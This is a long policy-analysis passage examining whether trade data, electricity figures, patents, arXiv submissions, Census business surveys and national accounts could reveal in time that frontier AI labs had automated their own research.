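Imports show how much computing capacity a country is adding, but not what anyone does with it. Customs declarations don't record whether an accelerator will train models, answer customers' questions or run research agents, and the same accelerator can switch between these uses from week to week.

Suppose a company with a million accelerators moves 100,000 of them from serving customers to running research agents. That is about as many as the whole country imported in a week of July in the central case above, but customs data would not show the change because the company bought no new chips.

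If the company bought 100,000 new accelerators instead, the servers would cost about $5.7 billion on the same assumptions. Even that would be hard to spot, because computer imports rose by $6.9 billion between June and July alone. So many companies are building data centres for customers that this construction can explain the rise without any research automation.

A speed-up that came from better software would be the hardest to detect. If a lab's agents found a way to run on a quarter of the computing they used to need, the lab could run four times as many of them on its existing chips. Imports might stay on their previous path for months, fall below it if the lab needed fewer new chips, or rise above it if more efficient agents made each additional chip more valuable. An unchanged import trend therefore would not show that research was proceeding at its usual pace.

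Imports are more useful for testing rival explanations of faster AI progress. If AI models started to improve much faster while imports and chip sales stayed on trend, a large new supply of chips would be a less likely cause, and better software or a shift of existing chips into research a more likely one. METR reasoned in a similar way with Anthropic's internal data when it found that growth in training compute did not explain the company's faster progress. National imports provide a much cruder test, because one lab can get more chips while the country's total stays on trend.

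Chip trade data would give the best warning if compute were a strict bottleneck, as Erdil and Barnett expect, because at least some of the extra chips labs needed would pass through customs before being used for research. Even then, an analyst would want to see price-adjusted growth above trend for several months in both US imports and Taiwanese exports. Higher customer demand could produce the same pattern.

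### What electricity statistics measure

Electricity meters record use instead of purchases, so they avoid some of these problems. Chips sitting in a warehouse draw no power, and a chip made in Arizona draws as much as an imported one. But most official electricity figures do not report data centres separately, and the ones that do are estimates.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes electricity sales for each state about two months after the month ends. It divides customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, and counts most data centres as commercial, along with offices, shops and hospitals. The agency also publishes hourly demand for each region of the grid within about a day, which is faster than any trade statistic. That series covers everyone on the grid, so a heatwave can change total demand far more than a new data centre does.

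The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It published the figure in April 2026, almost four months after the year ended. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is government-funded, estimated in December 2024 that US data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023.

Both electricity estimates depend partly on server shipment data and assumptions about how much power each server draws, so they are not an independent check on chip numbers. If the shipment data missed a group of chips, the estimates would probably miss them too.

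| Series | Usual publication lag | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | About 9 days | Type of product and destination |
| Early US goods imports | About 4 weeks | Broad groups such as capital goods |
| Full US trade report | About 5 weeks | Computers, accessories and semiconductors |
| US hourly grid demand | About a day | Region of the grid |
| US electricity sales | About 2 months | State and type of customer |
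| International Energy Agency estimate | About 4 months after the year ends | Data centres, by modelling |
| Lawrence Berkeley estimate | About 12 months | US data centres, by modelling |

If each of the 424,000 accelerators imported in July needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, together they would draw about 0.85 gigawatts. That would add about 1.5% to the power used by the world's data centres, which averaged about 55 gigawatts in 2025. Running constantly for 30 days, the chips would use 0.6 terawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of the electricity sold in the United States in a month. A year of such imports would be easy to see in the electricity statistics of a state where many of the data centres were built, but the electricity used by a single lab's research agents would be hard to see.

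### Can power use separate research from customer service?

A busy AI chip draws a similar amount of power whether it is serving customers or running the lab's own research. If a lab moved a tenth of its chips from customers to research agents, its monthly electricity use might hardly change. Software that let each chip do four times as much research might not change it either, if the lab kept the chips busy.

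The timing of a data centre's electricity use could reveal more than the total. Customers use AI mostly while they are awake, so a data centre serving one region should draw more power by day. A large training run draws power around the clock, with sudden drops when thousands of chips pause together. Research agents can also work all night. If a site that used to draw less power at 3 a.m. started running at full power at that hour, the lab might be using its previously idle chips for research.

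But that could also happen if the lab were serving customers in another time zone, running large jobs for businesses that can wait until morning, or training a model. Telling research agents apart from overnight customer jobs would require the lab's own records of what each chip was doing. Even the pattern is visible only in hourly readings from individual sites. Utilities have those readings, but the official statistics combine them with the demand of everyone else in the region.

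## Do patents and research papers register a speed-up in time?

Spending, staff, chips and electricity are inputs to research. Patents and papers record results, so in principle they could show that a lab had sped up without hiring anyone or buying more chips. But patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and frontier labs file very few. Papers appear much faster, but AI has made them so easy to write that their number is a weaker measure of research progress than it used to be.

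### From discovery to patent statistics

A company that wants a patent files an application explaining how its invention works. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes the application 18 months after the earliest filing date the company relies on. The examiner who decides whether to grant the patent takes an average of 22 months to give a first substantive response, according to the law firm Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), and any grant comes later.

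Suppose a lab discovers a better way to train models in January 2026 and files a patent application the same month. The table assumes that the patent office grants the patent six months after the examiner's first response. It also assumes that patent statistics still come out on the current schedules of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation.

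| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Discovery and filing | January 2026 |
| Publication of the application | July 2027 |
| Examiner's first response | November 2027 |
| Grant | May 2028 |
| WIPO's count of applications published in 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| National Science Board's count of patents granted in 2028 | May 2030 |

Someone who read every new patent application could learn of an invention after 18 months, but patent statistics would take from two and a half to more than four years to include it. If Claude helped Anthropic invent something in August 2026, when it led about 26% of the company's research, the patent application would normally become public in February 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human researchers before then.

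Some applications stay secret for longer than 18 months. A company that does not intend to seek protection abroad can ask the USPTO not to publish its application, according to the *Requests for Nonpublication* section of the office's examination manual. The invention then becomes public only if the office grants the patent.

The number of grants also depends on how fast examiners work. The USPTO reported that the average wait for a first response grew from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025, while the backlog of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 to 837,928. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced that first responses were outnumbering new applications for the first time in nearly a decade. If examiners keep reducing the backlog, grants could rise for several years even if companies invent no more than before.

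### How many AI patents are there?

The number of AI patents depends on what is counted. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) counts patent families, which group patents and applications for the same invention. Patent offices worldwide granted about 110,000 AI families in 2024. Three quarters went to inventors in China and 7,600 to inventors in the United States. The USPTO alone granted US inventors 12,000 individual AI patents that year. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts published families, whether or not an office has granted a patent, and finds more than 435,000 for AI in 2025.

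WIPO counted 37,808 patent families in 2025 for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. That was twice as many as in 2024. The doubling reflects earlier research, because an application published in 2025 would normally date from between mid-2023 and mid-2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. WIPO attributes the increase to the wave of research that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the effect of that release took about three years to show fully in the patent counts.

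One company can also distort the figures. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank filed almost 3,000 generative AI patent applications in 2023, and nearly all of them became public in 2025. They account for about a sixth of the worldwide increase in 2025. Japan's total rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, but without SoftBank it would have been around 850.

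Counting AI patents also requires deciding which patents are about AI. The National Science Board uses the technical classes that patent offices assign to each invention, and links some of those classes to AI. USPTO economists instead trained a machine-learning model to identify eight kinds of AI from the patent documents, including computer vision, speech and AI hardware (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025, *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*).

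The new model and its predecessor often disagreed. Of the documents that at least one of them labelled as machine learning, the other rejected 70%. Pairolero and colleagues checked 229 disagreements by hand and reported two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of documents labelled AI that really are about AI, and recall is the share of real AI documents that the model finds. Together they show how far a count is off:

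number labelled AI / true number = recall / precision

The new model had a recall of 79% and a precision of 68%, so it would label about 116 documents as AI for every 100 that really are. The old model, with a recall of 21% and a precision of 50%, would label only 42. Switching models would therefore almost triple the count for these documents, even if the number of AI inventions stayed the same. The effect on the whole dataset is smaller, because the calculation covers only documents on which the models disagreed. Still, an analyst would need to relabel all the earlier years before comparing them with new ones. The data in USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* still end in 2023, according to the official catalogue entry, which was updated in June 2026.

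Counting only important patents would filter out some of the noise, but it would take even longer. The National Science Board measures a patent's importance by how often later patents cite it, and waits at least three years for citations to build up. Its 2026 report gives this measure for patents granted in 2021.

### What frontier labs patent

OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, according to data from the company IFI Claims in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Samsung filed 682 for AI and Google 671, while DeepSeek and xAI filed none. Most applications filed after January 2025 were still secret when Axios published these figures in July 2026, so the figures presumably count applications that became public in 2025 and describe older work.

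These numbers bear little relation to what the companies achieved. OpenAI and Anthropic released some of the world's most capable models in 2025, and Samsung did not. WIPO found that OpenAI's few patents cover product features such as text editing and image generation, rather than the basic design of its models. It concluded that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving quickly.

It makes sense for a lab to keep its research methods secret instead of patenting them. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the owner has to explain how the invention works. If a rival copied a training method inside its own data centre, the owner might never find out. The patent analysts at PatentVest add that OpenAI published some of its science years ago, which prevents anyone from patenting it now. They also report that Anthropic owns about seventeen patent families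 but filed only about one of them itself, so growth in a lab's portfolio may come from purchases.

Annual patent counts for a single lab can also be too small to show a trend reliably. If Anthropic filed an average of seven applications a year, each independent of the others, it would file ten or more in about one year in six by chance. Companies often file related applications in batches, so the real swings would probably be larger. A lab could double its pace of research without any clear change in its patents, and its filings could double in a year just because it had a new head of patents.

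Large technology companies file enough applications for a steadier series, but the subject of a patent doesn't show whether people or AI did the research. Axios reports that US applications related to AI agents rose by 40% in 2025. These are inventions for building or using agents, and people may have made all of them. The BERD Survey's AI figures have the same limitation.

### Why AI never appears as the inventor

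Under US law, only a human can be an inventor. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from February 2024, tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

To count as the inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific, settled idea of the solution. A general goal or research plan is not enough. If a researcher thinks of a new training method and asks AI agents to test it, the researcher is the inventor, even if the agents do all the remaining work. But if the researcher only asks for a cheaper way to train models, and the agents come back with a method nobody had thought of, then on a strict reading no human conceived it and the lab cannot validly patent it.

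As AI chooses more of the ideas, a lab may have fewer inventions that it can patent and more reason to keep them secret. Automating research could therefore cause patent filings to fall. However, a lab might name the researcher who supervised the agents as the inventor, since the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

The guidance does not require companies to report how much AI contributed. In *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to document what people contributed and avoid naming AI systems in their applications. Labs may therefore keep detailed internal records of who thought of what, but very little of this will reach the public file. Foreign records don't supply the missing information either. If a company's earlier application abroad names both a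 person and an AI system, its US application must list only the person.

Requiring patent applicants to state on the application form whether AI assisted with the invention would at least give statisticians a series to follow. But applicants would have a reason to understate AI's role, because an honest answer could cast doubt on whether the named person was the inventor.

### Papers are faster but harder to interpret

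Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before journal review. arXiv publishes its monthly paper counts almost immediately, and announced the total for September 2026 on 1 October. These counts are not official statistics, because arXiv is not a government agency.

That total was 40,363 submissions, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, then by 40% a year over the next two years. In arXiv's AI category, they grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi, 2026). Gault (2026) gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, but this is hard to reconcile with the total. Unless other fields shrank, sixfold growth would mean that computer science, the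 largest field on arXiv, made up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024.

The number of papers is the product of two things:

papers = findings × papers per finding

Submissions would roughly double if researchers made 50% more findings and wrote 31% more papers about each. They would also roughly double if researchers made only 10% more findings and wrote 78% more papers about each, so the total alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

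arXiv's own account suggests that much of the growth came from cheaper writing. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories. Gault quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. A fairly small share of authors was sending in many weak papers and taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time. The figures also count papers that arXiv received, including ones its moderators went on to reject.

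In a post she drafted with Claude, Avasthi argues that science itself has become faster, and that someone with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. That is probably true of some of the new papers, and AI did speed up some of the coding and data analysis behind them. But faster work at universities and small companies would not show that frontier labs had automated their own research.

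### What the cap does to the series

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Submissions still rose by 4% to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi had warned that the cap would make the flow of papers depend on how much time moderators have. The October record suggests that the cap was not yet holding down the total, perhaps because most people never wanted to submit more than two papers a month.

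The cap could still hide a sudden change. Suppose an author finishes five papers in October. They can submit only two that month, two in November and one in December, so a burst of work looks like three ordinary months. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. If so, the cap would delay papers by someone working alone with AI agents but not those from large teams.

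It was also the latest of four changes within about a year. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Each of these rules could lower the count whether research was speeding up or slowing down. An analyst could adjust for one change, but four so close together leave hardly any stable period for comparison.

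### Could a government monitor publications continuously?

Before the current surge in papers, CSET proposed in *Measuring AI Development* that the US government follow research continuously instead of testing AI systems from time to time. CSET's Map of Science sorts the world's papers into clusters of related work. Analysts would look for fast-growing clusters, ask specialists what was happening in them, and then check whether AI systems were also scoring better on the field's benchmarks. CSET tried this on three topics: recognising the same person in different images, identifying speakers by voice, and generating images.

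The benchmark check is sensible because papers could multiply simply by becoming easier to write. If papers on a topic multiplied while benchmark scores stayed on their old trend, analysts would have reason to doubt that the research had sped up. The method also gives heavy weight to preprints, so it avoids the long delays of patents.

The Map of Science depends on researchers publishing their work, and frontier labs now choose carefully what to release. If a lab found a way to make its research agents twice as productive, publishing the method would help its competitors. The idea might not appear in the Map of Science until someone outside the lab rediscovered and published it. Publications could even decline as research sped up, if labs kept more of their best methods secret.

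Monitoring would miss more at some labs than at others. DeepSeek filed no AI patents in 2025 but published a paper on how it trained its R1 reasoning model, so tracking preprints would have picked up work that patent statistics missed. Preprint tracking may therefore be most useful for following labs that release their models and methods openly.

The benchmarks in CSET's proposal have remained more useful than the publication measures, because outsiders can test a released model even if its developer publishes nothing about how it works. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to date the acceleration in AI capabilities to April 2024. A government could run similar tests within days of a release, but the results would come late if the lab had already used the model for its own research for months. A higher score also would not show whether people or AI systems had done the work behind it.

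## Can frequent business surveys of AI use fill the gap?

Patent statistics are slow, and papers cover only what labs choose to publish. Governments can also ask businesses about their use of AI. The US Census Bureau does this every two weeks in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It publishes the results quickly, but it asks only whether a business uses AI at all, and it has changed the question twice within a year.

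### How BTOS works

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million employer businesses, which the Bureau replaces every year. The Bureau divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks. Most questions are about the previous two weeks or the next six months.

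For the reference period that ended on 4 October 2026, the Bureau collected answers from 5 to 18 October and published the results on 22 October, 18 days after the period ended. The equivalent lag for the BERD Survey is about 21 months.

Answering is voluntary, and only about 10 to 15% of businesses respond, Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 report from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The survey still gets 20,000 to 30,000 responses every two weeks. To save time, the Bureau does not correct errors in them.

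In the 22 October release, 24.6% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate was 17.3% in November 2025, according to a table of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large businesses use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found rates of 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The four smaller size groups each averaged between 21% and 24%.

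The AI use rate this spring was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and 19.8% nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The sector's rate had not changed significantly since December, although by May Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. The sector figures also leave out companies that operate in more than one sector, probably including some of the largest technology companies.

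Other sources give very different estimates of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in payments data from Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as AI.

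### Two changes to the question

| First collection | What the question asked about | Last rate before the change | First rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | None | 3.7% |
| 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | About 10% | 17.3% |
| 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function | 24.6% | 24.2% |

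The original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. Under that wording, the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 (Census data cited in Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*) to about 10% two years later, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. When the Bureau changed a few words to broaden the question, the rate jumped by seven points, more than it had risen in those two years.

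A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, and the Bureau never collected the three missing rounds. The survey resumed with the new wording. Because the Bureau never asked both questions in the same period, nobody can say exactly how much of the jump was due to the wording.

The second change followed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the survey officially still measures the same thing.

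The definition may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). For now, anyone looking for federal statistics on AI has to search under both terms. Willison noticed the change only when he could not find the old question in the latest data file. Some agencies use both names on the same page, and California has ordered its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

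So far the new name has had little visible effect on the share of businesses that say yes. Each fortnight's answers come from a different panel, so it makes sense to compare each survey with the one twelve weeks earlier. In the seven surveys before the change, the rate was between 1.7 and 3.2 points higher than it had been twelve weeks before. In the first two surveys after the change, it was 2.4 and 2.6 points higher, which is within that range.

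But the share of businesses that say they do not know whether they use the technology has risen to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The article adds that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name. A link is plausible, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability, and a bakery owner who writes adverts with a chatbot might not know whether that counts.

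The Bureau includes "do not know" answers in the total when it calculates the percentage of businesses using AI. If 2% of businesses switched from "yes" to "do not know", the rate would fall from 24.6% to 22.6%, about where it was in early August, even if no business had changed how it used AI.

### Why a threshold needs a stable question

Suppose that in September 2025 a government had decided to open an inquiry once 15% of businesses used AI. At the old rate of growth, the share would have reached 15% in the spring of 2027. With the new wording, the reported share passed 15% immediately, so a change to the questionnaire would have triggered the inquiry. The government could then have raised its threshold to allow for the change, but it would have had to guess by how much.

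The Bureau could take the inexpensive precaution of asking both versions for a while, sending the old question to a random half of a panel and the new one to the other half. With 10,000 to 15,000 answers to each, one fortnight would be enough to measure the effect of the wording to within about one percentage point, ignoring weighting. That would easily have been precise enough for the 2025 change, but measuring an effect as small as that of the new name would take several panels.

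Even a question whose wording doesn't change can give false signals. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data that seemed to show AI use at the largest companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Some readers took it as a sign that adoption was slowing. A year later, under the broader wording, AI use at these companies had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

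There are also good reasons to change a question. In *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, a chapter from the Census Bureau's research centre, Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) warn that people may misunderstand questions about new technology and answer "no" or "unknown" when they use it only a little. They also describe how the Bureau once planned to ask supermarkets about self-checkout lanes, which seemed certain to spread everywhere. Some chains then removed theirs, and Amazon opened shops that needed no checkout. A question about how much work people still do would probably stay useful for longer than one about a particular tool.

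### Why adoption is the wrong quantity

BTOS counts businesses, so a frontier lab has the same effect on the national rate as any other business with the same survey weight. The lab would also answer "yes" whether AI did 1% of its research or 90%. If Anthropic had been in the survey, it would have given the same answer in February and August 2026, even though Claude's share of its research rose sharply between those months.

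An AI lab may not be in the survey at all. Unlike the BERD Survey, this survey samples the same percentage of businesses from each group, regardless of how much research they do. It samples about one in five of the roughly six million employer businesses in the United States each year, so a lab has about a one in five chance of being included. A lab that is included one year is then left out for at least the next year.

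The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions, which comes closer to what a government would need. It collected the second set between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), and published the first results in April. One question asks whether the business used AI in each of 15 functions, including research and development. But a lab that used AI for one literature search would give the same answer as a lab whose agents ran all its experiments, or a shampoo maker that used AI to test a new formula.

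Another question in the supplement does measure degree. Of the businesses using AI, 10% had it take over tasks from workers, and 71% of those said it had taken over only a "small number" of tasks. Asked how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% of businesses said it had made no difference, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. These answers suggest that businesses can report more than a yes or no, but a lab with a growing headcount might report no job losses even while AI took over most of its research.

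### What a better question would ask

A useful survey would ask labs how much of their research AI does. It could measure this by tasks, hours or spending, though each measure has a weakness.

The most direct question is what share of last month's research tasks AI completed with little human help. Extra work, such as Claude's 800 error fixes, can inflate this share. If a lab's staff complete 1,000 tasks a month and agents add 1,000 small fixes, AI's share rises from zero to 50%, even though the staff are doing exactly what they did before. Weighting each task by how long it used to take a person, and keeping to a fixed list of tasks such as Epoch AI's, would reduce the problem.

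Asking labs how many hours their staff spend on each task avoids this problem, because the lab reports only what people do. If researchers used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 5 on choosing directions, and now spend 4 and 21, AI has probably taken over most of the coding. Headcount would not show this, since the same people are working the same 40-hour week. However, people are not very good at remembering how they spent their time, and researchers might also write less code because the lab has started a different kind of project.

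Spending on internal inference is easier to check than hours, since a lab has bills and usage records. But the price of running a model can fall as its use grows, so spending might stay flat while AI takes over more of the work. It would be best to ask for both hours and spending.

The survey should be compulsory for every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. It also matters who fills it in. Goldschlag reports a dispute over whether official surveys sometimes reach junior employees who know little about their company's technology. At a lab, the head of a research group could estimate the hours, and the finance department could supply the spending. Because the survey would cover so few companies, though, a statistical agency could hardly publish an average without revealing something about each of them.

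Asking businesses about their future use of AI could add some warning time. BTOS asks whether a business expects to use AI in six months, and a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%, as TechInformed reports. By late 2025 their forecasts were more accurate, with just over 20% expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. If labs could predict their own automation this accurately, a six-month forecast published 18 days after the reference period would give more than five months' warning. But labs would have reasons to exaggerate their automation for investors or play it down for regulators.

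### What reformers have proposed

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, most of them about AI's effect on the wider economy. He wants the Census Bureau to run the BTOS supplement every year and to include AI questions in every Annual Business Survey, whose AI results can be two years old when they appear. He also wants to add a question to the monthly survey of job openings about how many people employers hired or dismissed because of AI.

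His most useful idea for tracking researchers is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from payroll-tax records and appear about three quarters late. This would remove the main weakness of payroll-tax data, and Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes. Linking the records to the national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days, would make the hiring figures more current. The lack of a separate occupation code for AI researchers would remain a problem.

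The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says the measurement of tasks needs substantial work, because official lists of what each occupation does change slowly. It also recommends combining private data, which are fast but often unrepresentative, with official data that cover all businesses. Counting businesses can mislead. In one of the report's examples, only 3.2% of US firms used AI in 2016–2018, but those firms employed 12.6% of workers.

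The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate federal measurement of AI's effects on work. In June 2026 Goldschlag still described the hub as an aim of the plan and of two bills in Congress. Even if it were set up, a hub focused on the labour market would have little reason to ask what AI does inside a few labs.

Statistical agencies have acted on some of the other ideas. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the Census Bureau to add AI spending to that survey. Goldschlag reports that the 2025 edition is due to include a question on AI expenses. But by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only the data for 2023, and at that pace the first answers would not appear before the second half of 2027. A lab that runs its own models might also report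 very little if it takes the question to mean only AI services bought from other companies.

The Bureau has also begun to measure how much time AI saves workers, as CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported in August 2026. In September, the Bureau sought further public comments on revising BTOS to cover more of AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). A revision could add a question about the share of work that AI does, but the question would still go to a random sample of all businesses, and a frontier lab could decline to answer.

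## Would GDP, productivity and capital accounts show it?

National accounts add up what the whole economy produces, earns and invests. Their best-known figure, gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year. If automated research made AI improve very quickly, output should eventually grow faster too, and economists have worked out which parts of the accounts should change. But most of these figures can change only after people outside the labs use the better AI.

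### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) proposes six tests for whether a singularity is approaching, which he defines as improvements in information technology making the economy grow faster and faster. He sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year, while the US economy usually grows by 2 or 3%.

In his model, output depends on labour and on "information capital", such as computers and software, which becomes more productive every year:

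growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of national income (not the share of a lab's research spending that goes to compute). If the number of workers is constant and the bracketed term is 10% a year, output grows by 4% a year when α is 40% and by 8% when α is 80%. Faster growth also pays for more capital, which raises growth further.

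Whether α rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between capital and labour in the whole economy. If the elasticity is above 1, α approaches 100% and growth has no limit; if it is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and better computers eventually stop mattering. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year, growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years.

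| Test | Why the model predicts it | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Otherwise labour holds back growth | Ambiguous: about 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Fast-improving capital makes up more of the inputs | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Businesses shift towards the input that is improving | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
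| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | Information capital piles up quickly | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It grows faster than buildings and other machines | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | This would reveal gains that official figures had missed | No |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper, which would raise growth from the demand side. They were shifting it slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

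He then extended the two positive trends in a straight line and concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

Linear extrapolation is a poor way to predict something that might accelerate. For automated AI research, the larger problem is that Nordhaus's model doesn't include it. In the model, capital's productivity improves at a constant rate, and growth accelerates only because capital replaces labour in production. Nordhaus mentions other models, in which economic output feeds back into new knowledge, but sets them aside. *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about an earlier version of the paper, also notes that the model's rate of innovation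 never changes and that many other models are possible.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy whose data keep making capital more productive. Growth in the model can become explosive even if capital and labour are not the close substitutes that Nordhaus assumed, so failing his elasticity test would not rule out a singularity. Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. AI research could therefore become fully automated without changing the result of any of Nordhaus's tests.

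The capital share is also a sluggish measure by construction. In the model,

α / (1 − α) = a constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and effective capital is the capital stock multiplied by its productivity. At Nordhaus's value of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. Doubling effective capital per worker would then raise capital's share of income from 40% to only about 43%.

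### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, launched a revised set of tests called the Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise first and fall later. Businesses might build up capital before automation raises output much, but each machine should eventually produce more and more. Nordhaus had counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity.

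The tracker has twelve indicators:

| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
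| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

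Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of efficiency. At the launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. By 1 July, the interest rate had moved from neutral to mild, leaving two strong, four mild and six neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of an economic transformation either time.

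The network-adjusted capital share measures how much of the money spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital instead of workers, all the way down the supply chain. For product i,

n_i = k_i + the sum over all inputs j of (a_ij × n_j)

where k_i is the part of each dollar that goes directly to capital, a_ij is the part spent on input j, and n_j is the same measure for that input. Suppose a manufacturer sells a server for $100. It pays $15 in wages, keeps $25 as a return on its capital and buys $60 of chips. If 75% of the price of a chip goes to capital along its own supply chain, the server's network-adjusted capital share is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 70%.

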